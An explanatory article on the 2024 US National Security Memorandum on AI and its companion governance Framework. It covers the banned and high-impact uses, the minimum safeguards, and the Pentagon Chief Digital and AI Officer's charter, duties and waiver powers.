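# The 2024 US National Security Memorandum on AI and the Pentagon's Chief AI Officer

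## What the memorandum ordered and whom it bound

President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024, directing US defence and intelligence agencies to adopt artificial intelligence (AI) faster. A companion document released the same day, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) (the Framework), banned some uses of AI and attached safeguards to others. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) was responsible for applying both in the Department of Defense (since September 2025 also the Department of War). President Donald Trump rescinded and replaced NSM-25, together with its "associated guidance", on 5 June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

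### Two sets of rules

Both documents grew out of Executive Order 14110, Biden's general order on AI of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). Section 10.1(b) gave the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, 150 days to write rules for agencies' own use of AI. Section 10.1(i) exempted AI used as a component of a national security system from those rules. For that AI, section 4.8 gave the national security adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy 270 days to submit a proposed memorandum to the president. The memorandum had to guide agencies in adopting AI, with specific risk practices for uses that might affect the rights or safety of Americans and, "in appropriate contexts", of foreigners. It also had to address adversaries' use of AI.

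The budget office issued memorandum M-24-10 on 28 March 2024, the last day allowed. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by the office's director, Shalanda Young (2024), gave each agency 60 days to name a Chief AI Officer to promote its use of AI and manage the risks. It also required agencies to apply minimum practices to AI that affects people's rights or safety. The memorandum did not cover national security systems, but a footnote listed some of the policies that already applied to them, including the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI, its Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, and a set of ethics principles for the intelligence agencies. These policies predated NSM-25. The proposal for NSM-25 was due by 26 July 2024, and Biden signed the finished memorandum about three months after that.

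Much therefore depends on the definition of a national security system, which Congress set in section 3552(b)(6) of Title 44 of the U.S. Code. The definition covers any information system that an agency or its contractor uses for intelligence work, for cryptology related to national security, for command and control of military forces, or as an integral part of a weapon. It also covers systems critical to the direct fulfilment of a military or intelligence mission, except for routine administrative ones such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management. Any system that the rules on classified information protect at all times is included as well.

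Both the Framework and M-24-10 applied within the Department of Defense, but to different AI tools. A tool that helps a commander pick targets is part of a national security system, so the Framework applied to it, while M-24-10 applied to a tool that looks for mistakes in soldiers' pay. However, a payroll system that stays classified from end to end would still count as a national security system, because Congress attached the exception for routine administration only to the clause about mission-critical systems.

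The White House intended either M-24-10 (or its successors) or the Framework to govern every use of AI by a federal agency. The Framework exempted some activities, including basic research and testing a vendor's product solely to decide whether to buy it. It applied to the AI function inside a system, so adding one AI feature to a large command network did not bring the whole network under the new rules.

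### The orders

The White House's 2024 *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25, title shortened here) set three objectives. The United States was to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and keep building an international framework for governing AI with allies and partners.

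The memorandum mostly assigned tasks to named agencies, and much of it had little to do with how soldiers or spies use AI. Biden told the departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security to use every legal authority they had to bring foreign AI specialists into the country. He told the White House chief of staff's office to speed up permits for data centres and power lines, and the intelligence agencies to look harder at foreign threats to American AI companies and chip makers.

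Much of the rest of the memorandum concerned testing. Biden made the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's main point of contact for AI developers. Within 180 days, the institute was to pursue voluntary testing of at least two frontier models before their public release. The memorandum defined a frontier model as a general-purpose AI system near the cutting edge of performance. The testers were to examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour on its own, or automate the building of other models able to do these things. The testing was "subject to private sector cooperation", so a company could decline to hand over its model without breaking any rule.

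Biden assigned classified testing to two other bodies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and codes, had 120 days to develop the capability to run rapid classified tests of how far AI models could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Department of Energy, which looks after the nuclear arsenal, had the same deadline for testing nuclear and radiological risks, although Biden asked it only to "seek to develop" the capability. Once the department had that capability, it was to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. It was to test the model largely as delivered and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning that might make it more dangerous. Agencies that ran or paid for safety tests had to share the results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed.

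The AI Safety Institute was to test only what a model could do if misused. Section 3.3(d) left it to the agency that wanted to use a model to judge, under the Framework, whether it was good enough for an American intelligence analyst or a targeting cell.

NSM-25 gave the Department of Defense and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI. The group then had six months to send written recommendations to the council that maintains the federal purchasing rules. These were to cover topics such as objective measures of safety, faster contracting, and simpler procedures for companies with no experienced contracting team. After that, the council had to "consider proposing" changes to the rules, which NSM-25 did not itself change.

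The memorandum also had a classified annex. The White House disclosed only that the annex dealt with further sensitive national security issues, including countering adversaries' use of AI. Any account of what Biden ordered is therefore incomplete, and the annex may well have mattered more to the NSA or the Pentagon than some of the public orders did.

### Section 4.2 and the Framework

Section 4.2 was the important part for the agencies' own use of AI. It opened with the risks that the head of each covered agency had to monitor and reduce: danger to life and property, harm to privacy, discrimination, operators who do not understand their tools, gaps in documentation, weak accountability, leaks of training data, poor performance, and deliberate manipulation by an enemy. A covered agency meant any intelligence agency, and any other agency when it used AI as a component of a national security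 system. The Executive Office of the President, which includes the White House staff, was exempt.

Biden did not write the detailed safeguards into the memorandum. Section 4.2 instead fixed what the Framework had to contain at a minimum:

- a Chief AI Officer in each covered agency, and a board of senior officials to govern its use of AI;
- a list of prohibited uses, and guidance on "high-impact" uses, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to security, rights or safety;
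- minimum practices for high-impact AI, including testing, checks on data quality and human oversight, with a process for waiving them;
- a yearly inventory of high-impact AI;
- a place for privacy, civil liberties and safety officials in the oversight of AI, along with training and protection for whistleblowers;
- cybersecurity guidance for AI in national security systems.

In *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote that the Framework was issued separately from the memorandum (NSM-25) partly because it was easier to amend. A committee of deputies at the National Security Council could approve changes to the Framework, while the memorandum carried the president's signature. CSIS also noted that the memorandum was concerned with frontier models and mostly passed over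 the AI of the preceding decade, such as face recognition, whereas the Framework applied to AI of every kind. The Framework could therefore cover an older image classifier used on a drone feed, which the memorandum would hardly address.

Section 4.2 also gave the heads of the main departments, and the Director of National Intelligence on behalf of 18 intelligence bodies, 180 days to issue or update guidance for their own components. They had to review it every year and keep it unclassified and public as far as feasible. Officers and analysts would in practice encounter the rules through this guidance.

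### The timetable

NSM-25 and the Framework came out on the same day, so their deadlines are listed together below. The 60-day deadline, the start of the minimum practices and the data-handling rules come from the Framework, and the other deadlines come from the memorandum.

| Days | Date | What was due |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23 November 2024 | Working group on buying AI |
| 45 | 8 December 2024 | Coordination group of the Chief AI Officers of eleven agencies, with those of the Department of Defense and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence as co-chairs |
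| 60 | 23 December 2024 | A Chief AI Officer and an AI Governance Board in every covered agency that lacked them |
| 88 | 20 January 2025 | *Trump takes office* |
| 120 | 21 February 2025 | Classified testing capability at the NSA and the Department of Energy |
| 180 | 22 April 2025 | AI Safety Institute's tests of two frontier models; departments' guidance; start of the minimum practices for high-impact AI |
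| 210 | 22 May 2025 | Working group's recommendations on purchasing rules |
| 270 | 21 July 2025 | Progress reports to the president; new or updated policies on handling data for AI |

Only the first three deadlines fell in Biden's term, and all three concerned appointing people and convening groups. Agencies did not have to start applying the minimum practices to new or existing high-impact AI until three months into Trump's term. The departments' first full report on what they had done would also go to Trump. Biden had planned for annual progress reports for at least five years, but the requirements that would constrain agencies depended on his successor.

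### Legal force

A presidential memorandum of this kind is an instruction from the president to subordinates. Presidents have issued such instructions since George Washington. The first example in the Heritage Foundation's *The Use and Abuse of Executive Orders and Other Presidential Directives* is his written request of June 1789 that officials held over from the previous government report on their affairs. The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), an opinion for the president's counsel, concluded that a directive has the same substantive legal effect as an executive order, because that effect depends on the substance of the president's action rather than the document's name.

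NSM-25 bound the agencies but not the companies that build AI, although the law firm Covington warned its clients in November 2024 that the requirements would directly affect suppliers of national security systems. People outside the government could not enforce the memorandum, because section 8(c) ruled out any right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the United States or its officials. A footnote to the Framework repeated the point. A person whom an agency had wrongly flagged with a banned AI tool could still sue under the Constitution or an applicable statute, but not for breach of the Framework. Compliance depended on reports to the national security adviser and the president, and on how much those two cared about it.

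Agencies also had to carry out the orders with whatever funds Congress had given them. Much of the authority over power plants and data centres lay with Congress and the states, and CSIS read the frequent use of "coordinate" in provisions on these subjects as a tacit admission of this.

The Justice Department also concluded that a directive stays in effect after a change of president until a president takes further action, unless its text says otherwise. On that reading, the April and July 2025 deadlines still bound the agencies on the day Trump took office. But a later president can withdraw such a directive without a vote in Congress.

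### Speed and safeguards

Biden's officials thought the policy's two aims, adopting AI and safeguarding its use, were compatible. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, argued in a speech on the day of the signing that safeguards would let agencies move faster, because "uncertainty breeds caution" and people are slow to try a system they doubt is safe and reliable. CSIS found this plausible and added that government staff fear breaking rules they have never heard of. A clear list of what is forbidden, with a known route to approval for risky cases, reduces some of that fear.

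That is a reasonable guess about how bureaucracies behave, but in October 2024 no agency had yet worked under the Framework. Each high-impact system also needed a risk assessment and an independent evaluation, which take time whether or not they increase confidence. CSIS was less enthusiastic about the rest of the push for speed. It thought hiring, contracting and security approvals were the right things to fix, but the problems had been well known for years and agencies had struggled to reform them.

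Several researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published their reactions together, and they worried more about capacity than about balance. Colin Shea-Blymyer counted eight deliverables that the AI Safety Institute was fully or partly responsible for completing within a year, and noted that it lacked significant funding and staff. Emelia Probasco thought that the process for licensing commercial AI services was still too slow and that too few service members had seen what generative AI could do for them. Sam Bresnick observed that the memorandum, which ordered agencies to adopt frontier models quickly, named no specific military applications for them. He said their value in military decision-making and logistics was largely unproven, and that the memorandum left out the smaller models that run on drones and other hardware.

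Writing after the election, Covington's lawyers would not predict whether Trump would rescind, replace or keep NSM-25, but they saw some chance of continuity based on the AI orders of his first term. They also found the Framework stricter in one respect than M-24-10, the budget office's rules for ordinary systems, because the Framework had nine outright bans on particular uses of AI and M-24-10 had none.

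## Banned uses, high-impact uses and the required safeguards

Under the Framework, the rules for an AI tool depended on what an agency wanted to do with it. The Framework prohibited using AI for nine purposes, some with exceptions. Agencies could use high-impact AI, and AI that affected federal employees, if they applied minimum practices. The White House encouraged but did not require them to apply the same practices to their other AI where practicable.

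### The nine prohibited uses

The Framework required agencies to obey domestic and international law when using AI, and prohibited them from using it "with the intent or purpose" of doing any of the following.

| Prohibited purpose | Limits on the ban |
|---|---|
| Profile, target or track people for exercising their legal rights, such as free expression | Applies only if this is the sole basis |
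| Suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer | Applies only if unlawful |
| Disadvantage people because of race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation or disability | Applies only if unlawful |
| Detect or infer a person's emotional state from data about that person | Exception for a "lawful and justified reason", such as the health of consenting government staff |
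| Infer a person's religion, race, ethnicity, politics, disability, sexual orientation or gender identity from biometric data | Applies only if the AI relies on nothing else |
| Estimate collateral damage and casualties before a strike | Allowed with rigorous testing and trained oversight |
| Make the final decision on a person's immigration status or entry to the country | None |
| Produce and circulate reports or intelligence analysis based solely on AI output | Allowed if readers get sufficient warning |
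| Remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons | None |

Only the immigration and nuclear bans were unconditional, and both were narrow. An AI system could still recommend refusing an asylum claim, as long as an officer made the final decision.

The two bans that cover only actions done "unlawfully" added little, since agencies already had to obey the law when using AI. Their main practical effect was that no official could grant an exemption. Liang (2024) pointed out in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* that waivers were available for the minimum practices but not for prohibited uses.

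Civil liberties lawyers objected most to the word "solely". In reactions that the online forum Just Security collected in October 2024, Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote that agencies easily get around such limits by pointing to some additional reason, "however vague or unfounded". Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, made the same objection. The wording does allow this. The ban would not apply if an agency tracked a protest organiser both because of the protest and because of a weak tip about trespassing. The Framework did not specify how strong the second reason had to be. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, was encouraged that the list existed at all and that it included emotion detection, even with the exception.

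The ban on casualty estimates allowed an agency to use AI for them if it met two conditions. The ban covered estimates made before a strike, including the identification of noncombatants. The agency had to test the system rigorously for well-defined uses and throughout its life, and the trained staff responsible for the estimates had to oversee it with "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The White House did not set a maximum error rate or a minimum amount of testing, so a commander could rely heavily on AI estimates and still comply.

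The nuclear ban allowed AI in the nuclear forces but required a human in the loop for any action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Because of the word "informing", the ban covered the warning and analysis that reach the president as well as the launch itself. AI could help interpret signals from an early-warning satellite, for example, but a person had to stay involved if that step was critical to the decision. The Framework defined neither "critical" nor "in the loop", so an operator with a few seconds to confirm a computer's conclusion might satisfy the wording. *How new White House AI memo impacts, and restricts, the Pentagon* (2024), published by the trade publication Breaking Defense, described the clause as reaffirming longstanding US policy. Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, renewed their commitment to the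 same principle in Lima on 16 November 2024.

### High-impact AI

Agencies had to review every existing or planned use of AI against the general definition of high-impact AI, which turned on whether its output was a principal basis for a risky decision. The risks that counted extended beyond security, rights and safety to international norms and democratic values. The White House also listed seven activities for which it presumed AI to be high-impact:

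- tracking or identifying people in real time by biometrics alone, for military or police action;
- labelling someone a terrorist, an insider threat or another kind of security threat, where the label could affect the person's safety, liberty, job, immigration status or constitutional rights;
- determining a person's immigration status, asylum claim or entry to the country;
- the activities listed in Appendix I of M-24-10, if they take place in the United States, affect US persons or bear on immigration;
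- work on sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials and devices that could unintentionally become usable as weapons;
- running malicious software that lets AI rewrite code in risky ways without human oversight, spread by itself, or damage critical infrastructure;
- using AI as the only means of producing and circulating finished intelligence analysis.

The presumption applied if AI "significantly influences" or controls the outcome of one of these activities, a lower threshold than being a principal basis for a decision. An agency could not avoid the presumption just by showing that an analyst also looked at other evidence.

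Appendix I added many uses familiar from civilian government. Mondaq's *OMB Issues Memo to Guide Agency Use of AI* counted 14 categories that the budget office presumed to affect people's rights, including risk assessments in law enforcement, biometric identification and medical diagnosis. But the Framework included these uses only when they had a link to the United States or its immigration system. For AI used on foreigners abroad, an agency had to use the other six activities or the general definition to decide whether a use was high-impact.

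The list did not name military targeting. A tool that recommends targets would seem to meet the general definition, since an error could kill civilians, but the department using it had to decide whether it did. In the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024), held the day before the release, a reporter noted that AI targeting was already supporting American strikes in the Middle East and asked about safety and a possible ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The officials pointed to the Framework, a US-sponsored international declaration on military AI, and the Pentagon's existing directive on autonomous weapons.

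The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) continued to govern AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", rigorous checks of hardware and software, and realistic testing. It restricts such weapons without prohibiting them. Breaking Defense concluded that neither NSM-25 nor the Framework put significant new limits on these weapons, which are the main worry of many arms control activists.

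### AI that affects federal personnel

A separate category covered AI whose output was a significant basis for a decision with a legal, material or similarly serious effect on service members, federal civilian employees or people with a job offer from an agency. The White House presumed that AI belonged in this category if it controlled or significantly influenced hiring, pay, promotion, demotion, dismissal, or findings about an employee's performance or physical or mental health. These systems had to follow all the minimum practices for high-impact AI and four additional safeguards.

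Department heads had to add to the lists of prohibited, high-impact and personnel-affecting uses as their missions required. They had to publish their additions to the prohibited and high-impact lists, although a list could have a classified annex.

### The twelve minimum practices

The Framework set twelve practices, which agencies had to start applying by 22 April 2025. A Chief AI Officer could waive individual practices, in writing, for up to a year.

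An agency had to write a risk and impact assessment that gave the AI's purpose, expected benefits, possible failures and remaining risks, and showed that the AI suited the task better than the alternatives. The assessment also had to cover the data's origin, reliability and relevance, whether the data were sufficient for the range of inputs the system would meet in use, and how the agency would measure and limit errors. Developers of commercial models often keep their training data private, in which case the agency had to get an adequate description from them. Under a separate practice, agencies had to look for and reduce unlawful discrimination and harmful bias, including differences in accuracy between demographic groups.

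The Framework said agencies "should not" use AI if its benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh the unmitigated risks". This was the closest thing in the Framework to a general stopping rule. However, the bans used the stronger "shall not", and the agency that wanted to use the AI judged whether it met this test.

**Testing.** The agency had to test the system in a realistic setting to confirm that it worked as intended and that the safeguards reduced the risks enough. If the system failed the test, the agency should not use it. The White House encouraged pilots and limited releases for the last stage of testing.

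**Independent review.** A reviewer who was not directly involved in building the system had to evaluate it for its planned use and make the results available to the agency's AI Governance Board, "to the extent practicable". The reviewer could be the Chief AI Officer or another official at the agency. The review was therefore independent of the developers but not of the agency, which was under orders to adopt AI faster.

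Five practices concerned staff. Agencies had to assess operators and train them in the specific tool, its limits and the ways it fails. They also had to guard against "automation bias", the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. A human had to consider or oversee decisions based on AI, with clear responsibility for them. Agencies had to give staff protected channels for reporting unsafe or prohibited uses. They also needed a process for senior leaders to approve uses with especially serious risks, including harm to the country's reputation or foreign policy.

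Once the system was in use, the agency had to keep monitoring and testing it, and share the test results with its operators. People had to review periodically whether the context, risks or benefits had changed, and the agency had to deal with new risks as they appeared.

Most of these are ordinary good practice for complicated software, and the Framework let agencies set nearly all the thresholds. The same text could therefore cover both a translation tool and a cyber weapon, but two agencies could follow all twelve practices and set very different standards.

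### The inventory and the oversight reports

Every year, each covered agency had to list its high-impact uses of AI, including those under waivers, and send the list to the national security adviser. Each entry had to describe the use, its purpose and benefits, its risks, and what the agency was doing about them. The Framework did not require agencies to publish the list, but large departments and the Director of National Intelligence had to publish the total number of waivers and how many were active.

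Privacy and civil liberties officers, or other oversight officials, had to report to their agency head at least once a year on their oversight of AI. The reports were to be unclassified and public as far as secrecy rules allowed. The officials also had to report misuse within the agency and, where appropriate, to the national security adviser.

### A worked example: flagging insider threats

Suppose an intelligence agency wants an AI system on its classified network to flag employees who may be leaking secrets. The network is a national security system, so the Framework applies to the AI.

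The agency first has to check whether any of the bans apply. It cannot track an employee solely for lawful political activity. If the software scores how angry or resentful people sound in their messages, it infers emotional states, so the agency needs a "lawful and justified reason" to use it. The agency would probably argue that catching spies is one, but this is unclear because the Framework's only example is protecting the health of consenting staff.

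The system is high-impact because someone labeled an "insider threat" could lose their job or be arrested. It is also personnel-affecting if its output is a significant basis for dismissing someone or for similarly serious decisions, such as withdrawing access to classified information. In that case, the agency needs all twelve practices and the four extra safeguards.

The assessment has to compare the system with alternatives, such as simple alerts for large downloads. The number of false alarms matters in that comparison. If ten of 100,000 employees are leaking, a system that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else produces about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags would be leakers. That might be acceptable if a flag only starts a discreet check by a trained investigator, but it would be very hard to justify if a flag automatically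 suspends someone's access.

The data are a problem too, because there are few known leakers and the next one may behave differently. The agency should test the system on realistic network activity, perhaps in one office, before wider use. It also has to check whether some groups, such as employees with relatives abroad, trigger more false alarms. Someone outside the development team then evaluates the system and makes the results available to the AI Governance Board.

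Investigators need training on how often the system is wrong, and a human must be accountable for each decision. After launch, the agency keeps measuring errors. If the agency changes its working hours, night-time logins may become normal, and the system may need adjustment.

The four extra safeguards concern the employees themselves:

- The agency consults the workforce and its representatives about the design and use of the system, as appropriate.
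- It notifies employees about the AI and obtains their consent, again as appropriate.
- It tells an employee when AI informed an adverse decision, such as the loss of access to classified information, if law and policy allow.
- It gives an employee who disputes the decision a timely human review and a possible remedy, where practicable and lawful.

Under these qualifiers, an agency could reasonably refuse to tell a suspected spy about an open investigation. It would have less reason to withhold notice after closing the case and dismissing the employee, but the Framework did not distinguish between the two situations. Finally, the agency lists the system in its annual inventory, and its privacy and civil liberties officer can examine the system for the oversight report.

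### Self-policing and secrecy

Advocacy groups had complained about secrecy before the Framework existed. In a letter to Biden's advisers that the Brennan Center (2024) published in July, they welcomed M-24-10 as important progress but objected that little was known about the government's AI despite pledges of transparency. After the Framework's release, the ACLU said national security agencies would be allowed to "police themselves", according to ABC News' *New rules for US national security agencies balance AI's promise*. The Center for Democracy and Technology also thought the policy relied too much on self-policing, Miller (2024) reported in *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups*.

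The text supports this criticism. Each agency categorized its own systems, tested them and weighed their benefits against their risks. The agency's head chose the oversight officials, who reported to the head or the principal deputy. Some oversight sat outside the agency, because the national security adviser received its inventory and notice of each waiver. But the adviser worked for the president who had ordered faster adoption.

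Patel doubted that internal offices could provide effective oversight. She wrote that the Department of Homeland Security's civil rights and privacy offices could not stop religious profiling or intelligence reports on journalists because they had weak powers and lacked support from leaders. She and Toomey favoured a role for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes. Neither NSM-25 nor the Framework mentioned the board. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, suggested that the National Security Council lead a review of high-impact operations across agencies, and urged Congress to find out how the agencies were carrying out NSM-25.

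Toomey also criticised the lack of notice and redress for individuals. This was the largest gap between insiders and outsiders. The employee in the example above had some prospect of notice and an appeal, while a traveller whom a similar system put on a watchlist had neither. The Framework did suggest that oversight officials make sure agencies could receive and redress complaints, but this helps only people who know or suspect that AI was involved.

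National security agencies cannot publish everything about their tools without helping the people they are watching. That is a good reason to keep a detection method from the public, but a weaker reason to keep it from Congress or a cleared outside body. In *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* (2024), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) found no clear requirement for independent oversight and few details on what public reports had to contain. After Trump replaced NSM-25, EPIC wrote more favourably about the Framework's "concrete steps" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

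### Did the rules speed up adoption or slow it down?

Biden's officials offered some support for their claim that safeguards would speed up adoption. One official on the press call said the administration had already seen agencies experiment less when law and policy were unclear. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) compared the rules with early railway safety standards, which let trains run faster because people had more confidence in them. The comparison fits testing better than the Framework's other parts, because it is harder to measure whether a surveillance tool burdens free speech than whether a track holds at a given speed.

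Michael Horowitz, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post on AI, told Breaking Defense that the policy balanced clear limits with rapid adoption. He also thought the Pentagon's decades of experience developing AI and setting AI safety policy would help.

R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, had the opposite worry. Its *Implications of Biden’s national security memorandum for artificial intelligence* warned that adversaries would ignore such limits, and said officials should keep reviewing the lists of prohibited and high-impact uses so that the lists did not unduly restrict national security work. The Framework's simpler amendment process allowed for such changes.

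Trump's officials went further. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 said that NSM-25 had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates", but it did not identify the mandates or name a project that they had delayed. The officials may have meant the Framework's instruction to Chief AI Officers to promote equity and inclusion, but that had little to do with testing a system or training its operators. The fact sheet also listed the Pentagon's agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their technology on classified networks. The department had announced these agreements in May 2026, a month before Trump rescinded NSM-25, so the memorandum did not prevent large-scale adoption, although the agreements might have come sooner without it.

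Horowitz dismissed the claim of a burden as rhetoric. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* contains separate assessments of NSPM-11 by Nguyen and Horowitz. Horowitz found more continuity than change in the policy itself, particularly in its requirement that human commanders remain accountable for the use of AI. The best evidence for settling the dispute would be a comparison of how long agencies took to approve AI systems with and without the minimum practices, but neither administration published one.

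## The Pentagon's Chief AI Officer: appointment, duties and later changes

The Framework let agencies set nearly all of its thresholds, so its effect in the Department of Defense depended heavily on the CDAO. The same official had to promote AI across the department, check that it was used properly, and decide when a programme could skip a safeguard.

### How the CDAO became Chief AI Officer

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, created the post of Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO) by memo on 8 December 2021, before the rules existed. She merged four existing bodies into its office: the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service, the Chief Data Officer's organisation and the Office of Advancing Analytics. The joint centre had worked under the department's chief information officer since 2018. The CDAO reported directly to Hicks, who later said the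 aim was an "empowered" office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress.

M-24-10, the budget office's memorandum on ordinary systems, gave agencies until 27 May 2024 to name a Chief AI Officer and let them choose someone who already held another post. All 24 of the largest agencies had named one by 29 May, according to Axios' *Federal agencies tap chief AI officers* (2024). The Department of Defense chose its CDAO, Radha Plumb. The earliest public record of this seems to be a budget office roster reproduced in MeriTalk's *Meet the expanded roster of federal agency CAIOs*. The department does not appear to have published a separate appointment order.

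In *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) found that 89 per cent of publicly named Chief AI Officers already had another major job, most often as chief information officer. They doubted that these officers could give AI governance enough attention. That worry applies less to the Pentagon, where the other job was also about AI. The department had asked Congress for $435 million for the CDAO in the 2025 budget, while the other agencies that sought money for their Chief AI Officers requested an average of $270,000. But the Pentagon's figure included AI projects as well as oversight, so it is a poor guide to how much the department meant to spend on compliance.

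### A late charter

Hicks had wanted a formal charter for the CDAO by 1 June 2022. She signed it on 18 November 2024, nearly two and a half years late and less than four weeks after Biden signed NSM-25.

The department's inspector general released a critical evaluation the same day. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) covered the period up to June 2024, when the charter and its accompanying detailed instruction were still drafts. Officials blamed the delays on the amount of coordination the charter needed across the department and a shortage of staff to publish policy. The evaluators concluded that the delays had left the CDAO's role unclear to the rest of the department.

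The evaluators found that the CDAO and the chief information officer disagreed about what "infrastructure" meant. Hicks had made the CDAO responsible for "enabling digital infrastructure", but the chief information officer already ran the department's information systems. The evaluators also found more than 60 official documents that still assigned responsibilities to the four bodies Hicks had merged in 2022. The draft charter and instruction would have cancelled or absorbed only six of them.

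In the office's reply, John Turner, the CDAO's acting deputy for policy, acknowledged that the department might not be getting the full benefits of AI. He attributed this to the department's siloed organisations and asked the evaluators to say so, but they refused because they had no evidence for it. They closed their recommendation on a plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy after the office supplied the plan, but kept open their recommendation on the charter and the instruction. Federal News Network later reported that the published charter would help define the office's role.

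The charter is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 5105.89, Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024). It makes the CDAO the department's Chief AI Officer "pursuant to Executive Order 14110" and refers to "other applicable Presidential policies and guidance". The second phrase became useful when Trump revoked Biden's order two months later. The CDAO is also the department's Chief Data Officer and its senior official for AI and machine learning, two roles that did not depend on the order.

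The CDAO can issue department-wide policy on AI, demand reports from other parts of the department, and lead the work on testing AI and applying the department's ethics principles. But the charter gives the CDAO direct control only over the office's own staff and organisations, so the CDAO could write a rule for an Army targeting tool but would not command the programme's managers. Any policy has to go through the department's usual coordination, and messages to the Army, Navy and Air Force normally go through their civilian secretaries.

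### Duties under M-24-10

The department published its plan for complying with M-24-10 on 24 September 2024, the deadline. Under the plan, the CDAO's office would use the department's budget process to collect information on uses of AI, and the department's components would sign certifications of compliance.

Using the budget was sensible in a department with so many separate organisations, since nearly every large project has to ask for money. But this approach is less likely to catch a free tool, or an AI feature that a supplier adds to software the department already owns. The certifications also depended on components knowing what they were using. Congress had exempted the department from the yearly public inventory of AI uses that other agencies had to produce, so outsiders had no list to check the results against.

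The CDAO Council was the department's governing body for AI. Under the charter, the CDAO chairs the council, which oversees data quality and settles disputes about the use of AI. According to MeriTalk, M-24-10 had instead asked each large agency's deputy secretary to chair its board, with the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair. A deputy secretary can overrule the head of a military service's AI programme much more easily than a CDAO can.

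### Duties under NSM-25 and the Framework

The Framework suited the department's existing arrangement better. It required the Chief AI Officer, or someone the officer designated, to chair the AI Governance Board, and it let agencies use a body they already had as the board. The White House wanted the board to include the officials responsible for privacy and civil liberties, law, budgets, purchasing, data and cybersecurity, along with people from the part of the agency that would use the AI. The board had to meet as often as necessary to judge whether the AI was performing as intended.

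The Framework also required the Pentagon to complete a yearly inventory, and the CDAO had to create and maintain the department's list of high-impact uses.

Many of the officer's other duties concerned the adoption of AI. The CDAO had to remove barriers to responsible use, recommend where to invest, help find skilled staff, and advocate for AI inside the department and in public. The CDAO also had to set up controls to ensure the department used only compliant AI, and carry out risk assessments where necessary.

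The charter calls the CDAO the department's "principal officer responsible for accelerating the adoption" of AI, which gives the CDAO a reason to be lenient when a programme asks to skip a test. But programme managers may be more willing to bring a problem to an office that can also help them with data, software and expert staff than to one that can only refuse requests.

NSM-25 also gave the CDAO a role outside the department, as co-chair of the AI National Security Coordination Group of Chief AI Officers. Under the memorandum, three of the group's other members came from agencies inside the Department of Defense: the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery.

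The group had to look for ways to harmonise how agencies develop, buy, approve and evaluate AI for national security systems. For example, if the NSA had already tested a translation model, the Army might not need to start from scratch. The group also had to create a committee on hiring AI specialists by 22 January 2025 and deliver a joint report by 24 October 2025. It could not impose a common standard on its members, and department heads still issued their own guidance.

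### How a waiver worked

The CDAO's most sensitive power under the Framework was to let a programme skip one or more of the minimum practices. The procedure had six steps:

1. The Chief AI Officer bases the decision on a risk assessment of the particular system and the setting in which people will use it, and consults the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers or other relevant officials.
2. The officer finds in writing that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. One of these grounds is enough.
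3. The waiver covers a specific AI application or component for up to one year. The officer can renew it.
4. The officer tells the agency's leaders immediately, and the department head and the national security adviser within three days. The report gives the scope of the waiver, the justification and the supporting evidence.
5. The officer keeps a central record of waivers, reviews each one every year, and reassesses it sooner if conditions change significantly. The officer can revoke a waiver at any time but has to report that too.
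6. The department publishes the total number of waivers each year and how many are still active. Its privacy and civil liberties officers include the details in their own yearly reports, as far as the protection of intelligence sources and methods allows.

The Chief AI Officer could not delegate waiver decisions, so a busy office could not hand them to the people running the project.

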